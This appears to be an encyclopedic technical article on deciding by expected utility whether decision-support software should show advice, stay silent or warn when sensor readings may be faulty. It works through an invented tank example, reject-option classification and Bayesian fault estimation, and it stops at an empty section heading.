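# Expected-utility gating of automated advice when sensor inputs may be faulty

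## What is expected-utility gating of advice?

Expected-utility gating is a method for deciding whether software should show its advice to a person when the measurements behind that advice may be wrong. The software can show the advice, stay silent, or warn the person that the measurements are doubtful. It calculates how good the results of each option would be on average and chooses the best one. The problem arises wherever software reads instruments and people act on its advice, as in chemical plants, cockpits and hospital wards.

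Suppose a plant stores a flammable liquid in a large, thin-walled tank, with nitrogen filling the space above the liquid. A single sensor measures the pressure in that space. Its reading has dropped well below normal, and the control-room software is about to advise the operator to add nitrogen. If the pressure really is low, this is good advice, because the outside air is pressing harder on the walls than the gas inside and may buckle the tank inward. But the sensor may be stuck, and the true pressure may be normal or already high. Adding nitrogen will then overpressurise the tank, which can rupture it or force flammable vapour out through its vents.

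The tank is invented, but its physics is ordinary. Todd Drennen explains in a guide to tank protection (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2019) that pumping liquid out of a tank or a spell of cold weather can create a vacuum inside it. Adding an inert gas such as nitrogen breaks the vacuum and keeps out air that could form a flammable mixture. He also lists the gas supply among the causes of overpressure. The example is simplified in that the pressure changes slowly enough for a person's response to matter. Pressure alarms on real tanks generally leave too little time for anyone to respond before the pressure exceeds the tank's rating, and real tanks have regulators and relief vents that work without an operator.

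The software in that control room is a *decision-support system*, which reads data and recommends actions to a person who makes the final decision. That person is the *operator*, here a plant controller, elsewhere a pilot or a nurse. *Advice*, or a recommendation, is a specific action that the system proposes, so "add nitrogen" is advice and "pressure low" is only information. The *gate* is the rule that determines whether the operator receives the advice, a warning in its place, or nothing. A *warning* is a message that the system's inputs are doubtful and that the operator should not rely on its advice. It concerns the instruments, unlike an ordinary low-pressure alarm, which concerns the tank.

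*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes a division of labour in which the software gathers and interprets the data, while the operator makes the final decision and carries it out, serving mainly as a safety check. An operator who took no part in reading the instruments has little to go on when one of them is wrong. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, holds humans ultimately responsible for physical safety and suggests training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses. A gate does part of that checking before the advice reaches anyone.

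### Choosing advice and displaying it

The software at the invented tank has to make two decisions that are easy to confuse. It must choose which action to advise, based on what would be best for the tank: adding nitrogen, stopping a pump, or leaving things alone. Displaying the advice is a separate decision, with different options and consequences, because a message affects the tank only by changing what the operator does.

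So "add nitrogen" can be the best available guess about what the tank needs and still not be worth showing. If the operator could walk outside and read a mechanical gauge, a warning that prompts them to check it may be more useful than a recommendation that makes checking seem unnecessary.

Research on advice from algorithms has mostly dealt with what to advise and how to present it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, added the question of when to advise. In their study of pretrial release, a person estimated how likely a criminal defendant was to break the terms of release, and the software showed its own estimate only when it was likely to improve on the person's. One component estimated the risk, and a separate advising policy determined whether the person saw the estimate. This design also applies when a sensor may be faulty, although the reason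 for withholding advice is different.

Noti and Chen acknowledge that a single program could do both jobs. Their reason for keeping the jobs apart is that a program trained on both at once might learn to distort its estimates to steer the person. At the invented tank, the program might nudge its pressure estimate upward because operators tend to add too much nitrogen. Decisions might even improve for a while, but nobody could then use the pressure figure for anything else.

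One argument for coupling the advice more closely with the gate is that effort spent perfecting advice people will reject is wasted. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) presents a method that uses people's past responses to advice both to shape the advice and to decide when to offer it. When sensors may be faulty, though, keeping the two separate seems like the better starting point, because engineers can then test the pressure estimate and the gate independently and find out which of them failed.

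Besides showing or hiding advice, a gate for sensor faults also needs the option of warning the operator that a sensor may be faulty. An operator who sees no advice cannot tell whether the tank is fine or the software has withheld something. A warning removes this ambiguity, but a needless warning about a healthy sensor could plausibly cause unnecessary downtime and distraction that leads to further human error. CISA lists erroneous alarms from AI among the causes of both.

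### How sensors fail

A *sensor fault* is a condition in which a sensor's reading no longer reflects the quantity it measures. The small random variation in every reading does not count as a fault.

*Tureis* (2026), a paper on faults in smart-home sensors, defines a stuck sensor as one whose readings stay constant for longer than expected. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Risk Evaluation Framework in System Control Subject to Sensor Degradation*, call this freezing. In the invented tank example, the sensor would have recorded a brief dip in pressure and kept reporting that low value after the pressure recovered.

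Bias and drift are errors of calibration, the relation between the true quantity and the number that comes out. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) describes this relation with two parameters, an offset and a gain, which in the simplest case combine as follows:

reading = offset + gain × true value + noise

An ideal sensor has an offset of zero and a gain of one. Bias is an error in one or both of these parameters, and drift is a change in them over time. The survey cites a data sheet for electrochemical sensors that allows the gain to drift by up to 5% a year, so after one year a true value of 100 might read as 95 or 105. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that a constant offset, which is a form of bias, may result from earlier drift.

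Sensor drift is hard to detect because real processes also change slowly. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) reports that, in simulated faults on meters that measure mixed flows, a sudden bias showed up as a jump, whereas a slow drift could be mistaken for a natural change in working conditions. A sensor can also mislead when nothing inside it is broken. Before the explosion at the Texas City refinery in March 2005, staff judged the liquid level in a tower solely by a transmitter whose calibration did not match the density of the liquid, according to Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020) in *Texas City Refinery explosion*.

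Dropout is a missing reading, caused by a dead sensor or a loose cable, for example. Readings can also arrive late or out of step with one another. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) treat these problems as a family of timing faults in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. A pressure reading that was correct twenty minutes ago can be badly wrong now.

Deliberate tampering can imitate any of these. *Manipulation of View* (2020), from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues methods of attack on computer systems, describes how falsified readings can lead operators to issue commands that damage their own plant. The malware Stuxnet replayed process data to operators to escape detection. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from several US agencies,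 reports that attackers recently manipulated the data on operators' displays and caused disruption and financial loss. Tampering also undermines the usual reasoning about faults, because an attacker, unlike corrosion, can choose the most harmful value for a sensor to show and make a second sensor agree with it.

### Why a plausible wrong value is worse than a gap

Windmann and colleagues group stuck sensors with missing data because both take information away. A stuck value is harder to notice than a missing one, which is obvious, because it often looks normal.

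That difference mattered in the accident at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol. At 3:05 the next morning, the level display froze while the petrol kept rising, according to *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulator of major industrial hazards. The gauge fed three alarms, but none could sound because the frozen reading was below all three alarm levels. The control-room staff relied on alarms to know when to act. An independent switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the tank roof, and soon after 6:00 the vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people.

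If the display had gone blank at 3:05, the supervisor would have had a clear reason to stop the delivery or send someone to look, and two and a half hours to do so. Because the display froze on a number instead, the supervisor had no such reason. A decision-support system fed by the same gauge would presumably have kept recommending that the filling continue.

Missing readings can do harm too. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) covers attacks that leave operators without readings, including attacks on US water utilities in 2026 in which intruders changed the passwords on controllers and the utilities could no longer monitor their equipment. Staff then have to work on the equipment by hand, which is slow and sometimes dangerous, but they know that the readings are missing. If a program fills each gap with the last value it received and doesn't tell them, the dropout becomes a stuck reading and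 they can lose that knowledge.

### Probability, utility and expected utility

The estimated chance of a sensor fault depends on the evidence available. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the gauge at Buncefield had been sticking on and off since the tank was serviced in August. Someone who knew only how often such gauges fail in general might have put the chance of a fault that night quite low, but someone who knew the gauge's recent record and saw its reading stay flat while a pipeline was delivering petrol should have put it very high.

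The *fault probability*, *f*, is the probability that a sensor is faulty, given all the evidence available now. It can change from minute to minute. In the invented tank, a low reading while a pump is drawing liquid out has an obvious physical explanation, which keeps *f* down. The same reading with every pump off and the weather steady is harder to explain, so *f* rises. Estimating *f* from such evidence is a separate subject.

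Deciding what to do depends on how good or bad each possible outcome would be, as well as how probable it is. *Utility* is a number that expresses how good an outcome is. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so only the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes matter. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

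Suppose that an action has a 0.9 probability of a good outcome with utility 10 and a 0.1 probability of a bad outcome with utility −50, all four numbers being made up for the arithmetic. Its expected utility is:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4

If doing nothing has a utility of 0, the action is the better choice. But if the bad outcome had a utility of −200, the action's expected utility would be 9 − 20 = −11, and doing nothing would be better, even though the action would still turn out well nine times in ten. A system should therefore sometimes withhold advice that is probably right.

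Expected-utility gating applies the principle of *maximum expected utility*. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) states that a decision maker should choose the alternative that maximises expected utility. A related quantity in safety engineering is risk, which Yuan and colleagues define as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the estimated loss. Expected utility counts gains as well as losses, and a gate needs both, because one that counted only the harm done by bad advice would never show any advice. Yuan and colleagues take their losses from historical data or expert judgement, and a plant that gated its advice would have to estimate its gains and losses in much the same way, including for outcomes it has never seen.

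### A faulty input and wrong advice

It is tempting to treat "the sensor is faulty" and "the advice is wrong" as one event. Either can occur without the other.

Suppose the sensor in the invented tank is stuck at a low value, and a pump then lowers the real pressure to about the same level. The reading is worthless as evidence, but adding nitrogen is still right. A small bias can be just as harmless, because a sensor that reads slightly too low does not change the advice when the pressure is far too low.

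Conversely, advice can be bad even when the sensor works, and a perfect sensor-fault detector would not block it. Suppose the pressure is low because a vehicle has broken a nozzle at the bottom of the tank. According to AIChE's guide, liquid can pour out of such a break faster than the pump would have removed it, and so faster than the vacuum protection can handle. The software reads the pressure correctly but has no data on the broken nozzle, so it recommends adding nitrogen, which cannot replace the lost volume fast enough.

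Yuan and colleagues build the distinction into their mathematics. For each sensor, they tabulate how often the software would still recognise each situation correctly if that sensor failed, and how often it would mistake it for another. A second table gives the loss from each mistake, with zeros wherever the software is right. A failed sensor therefore adds to the risk only to the extent that it leads to wrong decisions that cause a loss, and the sensors can be ranked by how much risk their failure adds.

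The same reasoning fits in one line. Writing P for probability and reading the upright bar as "given that":

P(advice wrong) = *f* × P(advice wrong | sensor faulty) + (1 − *f*) × P(advice wrong | sensor sound)

To predict the effect of showing advice, a gate needs estimates of both the fault probability *f* and how often the advice is wrong with and without a fault. Advice can be unsafe even at a low *f* if the software represents the tank poorly, and it can still be useful at a high *f* if the fault would seldom change the recommendation.

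## When should a system advise, stay silent or warn?

The rule is easiest to derive if the software assumes its sensor is correct and the operator always follows its advice. Real operators sometimes reject advice, which changes the utilities but not the method. In the invented tank example, the sensor shows low pressure and the software has chosen "add nitrogen" as its advice. The gate can give this advice, stay silent or warn, and the sensor is either healthy or faulty, so there are six possible outcomes. Their utilities are also invented.

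| Option | Sensor healthy | Sensor faulty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 100 | −200 | 100 − 300*f* |
| Stay silent | 70 | −30 | 70 − 100*f* |
| Warn | 60 | 40 | 60 − 20*f* |

If the sensor is healthy, advice leads the operator to add nitrogen to the tank promptly. Without advice, the operator notices the low reading and decides to add nitrogen a little later. After a warning, the operator walks out to read the mechanical gauge before adding nitrogen, which takes longer still.

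If the sensor is faulty, following the advice overpressurises the tank. Silence is less harmful, but the operator still sees the false reading and sometimes acts on it. A warning leads the operator to discover the fault and leave the tank alone, although the plant must still replace the sensor.

The last column weights each pair of utilities by the probabilities 1 − *f* and *f*. For advice, this gives:

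(1 − *f*) × 100 + *f* × (−200) = 100 − 300*f*

Advice is the best option when the sensor is certainly healthy, but it loses value fastest as a fault becomes more likely. Each percentage point of fault probability lowers its value by 3 units, compared with 1 for silence and 0.2 for a warning. Advising and warning are equally good when the fault probability *f* satisfies 100 − 300*f* = 60 − 20*f*, which gives *f* = 40/280, or about 0.143. The gate should show the advice below that threshold and warn above it.

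Silence is never the best option here, because it beats a warning only when *f* is below 0.125 and beats advice only when *f* is above 0.15. At the threshold, silence is worth 55.7 units and the other two options are each worth 57.1, so a modest change to the table could make silence the best choice.

The closest precedent for this calculation is LookOut, an office program that Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut estimated from an email's text how likely the reader was to want to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the reader, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment. Horvitz plotted the expected utility of each option as a straight line against that probability and found the two probabilities at which the best option changed. Asking was best between them, because a needless question annoys people less than an unwanted calendar,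 but people who want the calendar prefer to get it without being asked.

### The general formula

Only two differences in the table matter to the choice between advising and warning. With a healthy sensor, a warning is worth 40 units less than advice, and this is the loss from a needless warning. With a faulty sensor, advice is worth 240 units less than a warning, and this is the loss from bad advice. The two options are equally good when these losses, weighted by their probabilities, balance:

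(1 − *f*) × loss from a needless warning = *f* × loss from bad advice

Solving for *f* gives the threshold:

threshold = loss from a needless warning ÷ (loss from a needless warning + loss from bad advice)

For the invented tank, that is 40 ÷ (40 + 240), or one in seven.

More severe harm lowers the threshold because the loss from bad advice appears only in the denominator. If a rupture at the invented tank were five times as damaging, perhaps because people work beside it, the loss from bad advice would rise to 1,200 units and the threshold would fall to 40/1,240, or about 0.032. The gate should then warn even when the sensor is 96% likely to be healthy. Silence also becomes more dangerous, because an operator with a false reading and no advice may cause the same rupture. If the loss from silence relative to a warning also grows fivefold, silence is still never the best choice.

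Medical decision-making researchers have long had a formula of the same form for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although doctors have not widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. A sensor fault corresponds to the disease and a warning to the treatment, so for the invented tank B is 240, H is 40, and the result is again one in seven.

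Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that if doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, they count that outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the utilities. Engineers could easily make the same mistake. Some faults at the tank are harmless, such as a stuck reading that happens to match the true pressure. The −200 is already an average over all faults, including harmless ones, so an engineer who also lowered *f* to allow for them would count them twice and make the advice look safer than it is.

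### When false warnings make silence the best option

With a threshold of one in seven, about six in seven warnings are needless when *f* is only just above the threshold. Each warning may be justified on its own, but together they can cause *alarm fatigue*, in which people who receive many false alarms respond slowly, grudgingly or not at all.

Suppose that frequent false warnings cut the utility of warning when the sensor is healthy from 60 to 45, because the operator has grown slow to respond and repeated trips to the gauge disrupt other work. The expected utility of warning becomes 45 − 5*f*. Silence still beats advice above *f* = 0.15, but a warning beats silence only above *f* = 25/95, or about 0.263, where 70 − 100*f* = 45 − 5*f*. Between those two values of *f*, the system should stay silent.

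| Fault probability | Advise | Stay silent | Warn, originally | Warn, after many false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 60 | 58 | 44.5 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 50 | 56 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 40 | 54 | 43.5 |

At *f* = 0.2, the best option used to be a warning worth 56 units. Warnings have become less useful, so the best option is now silence, worth 50 units, which is no more than before. The plant has therefore lost 6 units, although the gate still selects the best available option.

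The change from 60 to 45 probably understates the damage, since an operator who has learned to disregard warnings will disregard some true ones. If the utility of warning about a faulty sensor also fell, from 40 to 10, silence would be best up to *f* = 0.385, so the system could stay silent about a sensor that was more than one-third likely to be faulty.

Applying the rule to one decision at a time has a weakness, because the threshold depends on its own effects. It determines how many false warnings the operator receives, and that number affects how much a warning is worth, which in turn determines the threshold. Engineers therefore have to compare whole policies by choosing a threshold, estimating how operators would respond after months of working with it, and recalculating. They can also make each warning less disruptive. A needless warning does much less harm if the operator can resolve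 it by glancing at a second display than if they have to walk across the plant.

### Checking the sensor first

The gate may have a fourth option, to check the sensor before showing the operator anything. In the hypothetical tank example, the software might compare the reading with one from a portable transmitter that a technician connects. The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility from learning something before deciding.

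Take the original table at *f* = 0.15. Without a check, the best option is a warning, worth 57 units. A perfect check would find the sensor healthy 85% of the time, and the gate would then advise, for 100 units. The other 15% of the time it would find a fault, and the gate would warn, for 40 units. The average is:

0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 40 = 91

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 91 − 57 = 34 units, and the check is worthwhile if its delay and other drawbacks reduce expected utility by less than that. The value of information can also be defined as the most a decision maker should pay for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using gains in expected utility to compare different decisions when attitudes to risk matter, so a gain of 34 units at one plant need not be equivalent to the same gain at another.

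The value of a check is greatest where the gate is most torn between advising and warning. Below the threshold, a perfect check is worth 240*f*, because it prevents the loss from bad advice whenever there is a fault. Above the threshold it is worth 40(1 − *f*), because it prevents a needless warning whenever there is none. The two expressions meet at the threshold, where the check is worth about 34.3 units. If a check costs more than that, the gate should never wait for one. Cheaper checks pay over a range of fault probabilities:

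| Cost of a perfect check | Check when *f* is between |
|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.042 and 0.75 |
| 20 units | 0.083 and 0.5 |
| 30 units | 0.125 and 0.25 |

The gate should advise below the range and warn above it. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived the same three-way division for medicine. A doctor should withhold treatment when the disease is improbable enough, treat without further tests when it is probable enough, and test only in between.

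Real checks make mistakes. Suppose the technician's comparison catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of healthy sensors. At *f* = 0.15, the gate would warn after a flag and advise otherwise, for an expected utility of 80.4 units. The check would then be worth 23.4 units, compared with 34 for a check that makes no mistakes.

At *f* = 0.01, the same check has no value because no result would change what the gate does. A flag would raise the fault probability only to about 0.075, since most flags would come from healthy sensors, and the gate would still show the advice.

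The calculation also treats the check as a yes-or-no test, although a second transmitter returns a number. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this simplification makes medical tests look less useful than they are. The best cut-off for a positive result depends on how probable the disease was before the test, and a calculation that fixes the cut-off in advance leads doctors to test too little. At the tank, a yes-or-no check discards the information in how far the two transmitters disagree.

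### When time is short

Delay can determine whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose the hypothetical check takes ten minutes and each minute of delay reduces utility by 2 units, whether or not the sensor is faulty. The total loss is 20 units, less than the 34 the check is worth at *f* = 0.15, so the software should wait for it. If a pump starts drawing liquid out quickly and each minute reduces utility by 6 units instead, the loss is 60, and the software should decide without the check.

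The same urgency changes the rest of the table. If silence and warnings each leave the operator to spend ten minutes working out what is happening, all four of their utilities fall by the extra 40 units. The threshold between advising and warning doubles, from 0.143 to 0.286. At *f* = 0.15, the gate that would have waited for the check should now show its advice at once, despite a 15% chance that the advice is wrong, because every alternative has a lower utility than before. If the urgency also made bad advice more damaging, the threshold would fall again.

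The expected utility lost by waiting can grow at different rates. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, measure this loss as the expected utility of the best action now minus that of the best action later. They distinguish urgency, where the loss grows with every moment of delay, from a deadline, before which waiting loses little or nothing. A tank wall that buckles at a particular vacuum is closer to a deadline. If the software could predict that the pressure would take half an hour to reach that point, a ten-minute check started immediately would lose almost nothing, but if the same check started twenty-five minutes later, the tank could buckle before it finished.

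Horvitz and Seiver add a version of the measure that accounts for people choosing badly after the delay. This matters for a gate because an operator who sees a false reading while the software waits for its check may act on that reading.

Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe a program that made this trade-off by itself. Their medical system, Protos, calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability of a disease and gradually tightened them, stopping when the expected benefit of further calculation was less than the expected harm from delay. In one simplified case, a patient had either a life-threatening breathing problem that required dangerous ventilation or a minor reaction. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against ventilation. When Horvitz and Rutledge made delay less harmful, it continued for 40 seconds, until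 the bounds were tight enough that further calculation could not change the recommendation. Completing the calculation for the urgent case afterwards led to the same recommendation, although they note that this does not always happen.

In the urgent case, delay made the treatment less valuable, so Protos needed a higher probability of disease to recommend it. Similarly, once the tank wall had begun to buckle, nitrogen would achieve less even if the sensor were healthy. Withholding the advice would then do less harm, so the threshold for warning would fall. Time pressure can therefore favour giving advice early in an emergency and withholding it later.

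### Chow's rule and selective prediction

Researchers in pattern recognition studied a similar problem long before decision-support systems became common. A program that classifies images or signals will mislabel some of them, and it may be better to give no label at all. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the standard cost-based treatment of this *reject option* to a 1970 paper by Chow. Under Chow's rule, the program picks the label with the lowest expected cost and withholds it if that cost exceeds the fixed cost of rejecting.

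Chow's rule is a special case of the threshold formula. Let a correct label have a loss of 0, a wrong label a loss of 1, and a rejection a loss of *c*. A needless rejection then loses *c* more than a correct label, and a wrong label loses 1 − *c* more than a rejection. The formula gives a threshold of *c* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*)), which equals *c*, so the program should reject whenever the probability of an error exceeds *c*.

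A gate for sensor faults needs the longer formula because the value of withholding advice varies. In the invented table, a warning is worth 60 units when the sensor is healthy and 40 when it is faulty. The gate can also withhold advice in more than one way, and silence and a warning affect the operator differently.

Chow's rule has recently been applied to testing language models. Jiang's *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses a scoring scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a stated confidence threshold. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the answer is at least 90% likely to be correct. Jiang shows that this is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − *t*.

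Jiang also asks how much the option to abstain helps a program that learns from examples with two possible labels. It doesn't help up to *t* = 0.5. Above that, the benefit depends heavily on what the program is learning. If it is learning a single cut-off, such as "pressure below some value", abstaining can reduce the expected penalty roughly in proportion to the penalty for an error. If it is learning a range with two ends and has plenty of examples, the improvement stays within a constant factor however large the penalty for an error becomes. These results assume that the examples contain no errors, which a faulty sensor would violate.

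The wider field is called *selective prediction*, and its researchers usually describe a system by two numbers. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of cases in which the system gives a prediction, and risk as the average loss in those cases. A designer can fix an acceptable risk and seek the greatest coverage, or fix the coverage and seek the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's costs. The system should make its best prediction, calculate the expected loss, and withhold the prediction if that loss is above a cut-off. (Predictions that fall exactly on the cut-off may need a random choice.)

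This equivalence is useful because the penalty for withholding advice can be hard to state, especially when, as Franc and colleagues note, it is measured in different units from the penalty for an error. A plant manager may find it easier to say "no more than 2% of the advice we show should be wrong" than to weigh a ruptured tank against an hour of lost production. But that target still implies a penalty for withholding advice, even though the manager has not seen it.

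### Why a fixed confidence cut-off is not enough

Many systems use a simpler rule and show a result whenever their confidence in it exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 90%. This rule is equivalent to comparing expected utilities only if the confidence accounts for sensor faults and the stakes stay constant.

A system's confidence in its advice often doesn't account for sensor faults. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could plausibly belong to more than one class, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike those the model learned from. A stuck sensor may trigger neither. At the invented tank, the false reading is clearly low, and the software has seen many low readings before. It could therefore assign 99% confidence to "add nitrogen", conditional on the reading being true, even though the sensor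 has a 30% chance of being faulty.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested when raising a confidence cut-off makes the remaining decisions more accurate. Raising it almost always improved accuracy when the uncertainty came from missing data, in settings that included online shopping and hospital triage, but it worked less well when conditions changed over time. In one test on film recommendations, with the number of past observations as the measure of confidence, raising the cut-off reduced accuracy at three steps, no better than withholding recommendations at random. Measures that accounted for how recent the data were, or how much several models disagreed, reduced the failures to one or two. A drifting pressure sensor poses the same difficulty because it delivers as many readings as a sound one.

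Even a perfectly calibrated fault probability does not justify a fixed threshold if the stakes vary. Suppose the engineers in the hypothetical tank example calculate the threshold of 0.143 once and use it in every case. One day, people are working beside the tank, the losses from a rupture are five times as large, and the sensor has a fault probability of 0.1. Because 0.1 is below the threshold, the system shows the advice, which has an expected utility of −26. A warning would have had an expected utility of 58.

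The same cut-off can also be too cautious. Suppose a second invented tank has relief vents large enough that bad advice mostly wastes nitrogen, so the losses from a fault are a tenth of those in the original table. The correct threshold is then 0.625. At *f* = 0.3, the fixed rule issues a warning worth 54 units when the advice would be worth about 75.

The threshold depends on the ratio between the two losses, so it doesn't change if both double. A fixed cut-off is therefore suitable only when this ratio stays constant. It is a reasonable choice for a gate that always handles the same advice on the same equipment under similar conditions, but a poor one for a gate that covers a whole plant, where some advice concerns a cooling fan and some concerns a tank of flammable liquid.

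### Where the utilities come from

Someone has to supply the numbers in the table, and the classic method uses imaginary gambles. The engineers first fix the best and worst outcomes, which at the invented tank are 100 and −200. They then ask an experienced operator to compare silence with a healthy sensor, for certain, with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. If the operator has no preference between them at *p* = 0.9, the utility of silence with a healthy sensor is:

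0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70

Horvitz and Rutledge measured the harm of delay in emergency medicine by asking what chance of instant, painless death a person would accept in order to otherwise escape the illness entirely, rather than be treated after a given delay. They used the answers to express the harm of each second of delay in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Their expert was Rutledge, who had worked in emergency medicine, so the figures in Protos reflect one physician's judgement.

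Groups can estimate a threshold without gambles. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked postgraduate students with healthcare experience to list the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly, which is the general formula in another form. At the tank, an operator who gave 14 points to the harms of needless warnings and 86 to the harms of bad advice would set a threshold of 0.14.

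The students' thresholds varied with the method. For a decision about treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, the points method gave thresholds of about 50%, but when some of the same groups decided how to treat a series of described patients, their choices implied a threshold of about 36%. People who weigh harms in a meeting may therefore endorse a rule that they would not follow at work. Thresholds also varied between groups. For a decision about HIV treatment, one group's threshold was 24% and another's was above 40%.

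LookOut's users could either enter utilities or set the thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen directly still implies a set of utilities, so engineers can work out the ratio it implies and reject the threshold if that ratio seems absurd. For example, a manager who wants the gate to warn whenever *f* exceeds 0.01 is treating bad advice as 99 times as harmful as a needless warning.

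Rough numbers are often good enough. Holtzman and Breese (1985), in *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty*, argue that designers should use sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see which ones change the decision, while they build a model and not just to check it afterwards. At the invented tank, halving the losses from a fault raises the threshold to 0.25, and doubling them lowers it to 0.077. If *f* is 0.02 or 0.5, the gate does the same thing at either threshold, so engineers who disagree by that much about the losses don't need to resolve the disagreement. If *f* is between 0.077 and 0.25, the disagreement matters. Errors in *f* matter there too, since *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that even Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

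## How can a system estimate whether a sensor is faulty?

The usual way to calculate the fault probability *f* is Bayes' rule, which combines a starting probability, the *prior*, with new evidence. Suppose that 1% of sensors like the one on the hypothetical tank are faulty at any given time, and that the software's automatic check flags 90% of faulty sensors and mistakenly flags 5% of healthy ones.

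Out of 10,000 such sensors, 100 are faulty, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. A flagged sensor is therefore faulty in 90 cases out of 585:

*f* = (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.154

The flagged sensor is still probably healthy, but its fault probability *f* is 0.154, just above the invented tank's threshold of 0.143, so the gate should warn. If the check raises no flag, *f* falls to about 0.001.

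Further evidence is easier to add using odds. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 99. A flag is 18 times as likely from a faulty sensor as from a healthy one (0.9 ÷ 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 18. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises a flag, the odds are multiplied by 18 again and *f* becomes 0.766. Showing the advice would then have an expected utility of about −130, compared with 45 for a warning.

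### Flags with a common cause

Multiplying by 18 twice is correct only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose both checks at the invented tank rely on the same outdoor thermometer. If the thermometer is wrong, both may flag a healthy pressure sensor. In the extreme case, the second flag always accompanies the first, so it adds nothing and *f* stays at 0.154. In a milder case, a healthy sensor that one check has falsely flagged has a 50% chance of being flagged by the other. The second flag is then only 1.8 times as likely from a faulty sensor, and *f* rises to 0.247.

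Repeating one check raises the same problem. NASA Tech Briefs (2003) describes a technique that applies Bayes' rule to the last few results of a fault test, instead of the common practice of declaring a fault when a fixed number of recent results are positive. In a simulation of a slowly drifting sensor, the calculated probability passed its limit as soon as "fault" results outnumbered "normal" ones. The technique treats every result as new evidence. In the invented tank example, a check that used a bad thermometer and ran every second could flag a healthy sensor ten times in ten seconds. The last nine flags would add no information, but *f* would still rise almost to 1.

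A common cause, such as a dust storm, could clog many nearby rain gauges at once. A clogged gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so software has to compare it with its neighbours to detect the fault. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, simulated blockages in data from weather stations in Oklahoma and Africa. Four existing methods detected isolated blockages well but struggled with large clusters. Two new methods that assessed all the gauges jointly did better on clusters.

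Tematelewo also describes a trade-off between speed and false alarms. A weather network can combine several days of data before it sends out a technician. An operator at the invented tank needs an answer much sooner, so must accept more false alarms or more missed faults.

### Residuals

Many checks start from a *residual*, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value a model predicts for it:

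residual = reading − predicted value

A model of the hypothetical tank could predict the pressure from the pump flow, the nitrogen supply and the temperature. The residual is the difference between the measured and predicted pressure. It is rarely exactly zero, even when the sensor works, because readings are noisy and models are imperfect.

The size of the residual is evidence too. Suppose that residuals at the invented tank follow a bell-shaped normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 millibars if the sensor is healthy and 15 if it is faulty. With the same 1% prior, *f* depends on the residual as follows:

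| Residual, in either direction | Likelihood from a faulty sensor relative to a healthy one | Fault probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 millibars | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 6 millibars | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| 9 millibars | 15 | 0.13 |
| 12 millibars | 433 | 0.81 |

A residual of 12 millibars makes a fault the most likely explanation, but one of 6 barely changes *f*, so small faults can be mistaken for ordinary variation. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) tested a detector on simulated wind-farm faults. The detector allowed for errors in its model to limit false alarms, and it missed three of nine faults. One of the three, in the generator speed, changed the residual by no more than its normal variability. If such a detector doesn't flag a sensor, that is only modest evidence that the sensor is healthy.

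### Detecting a fault and finding its source

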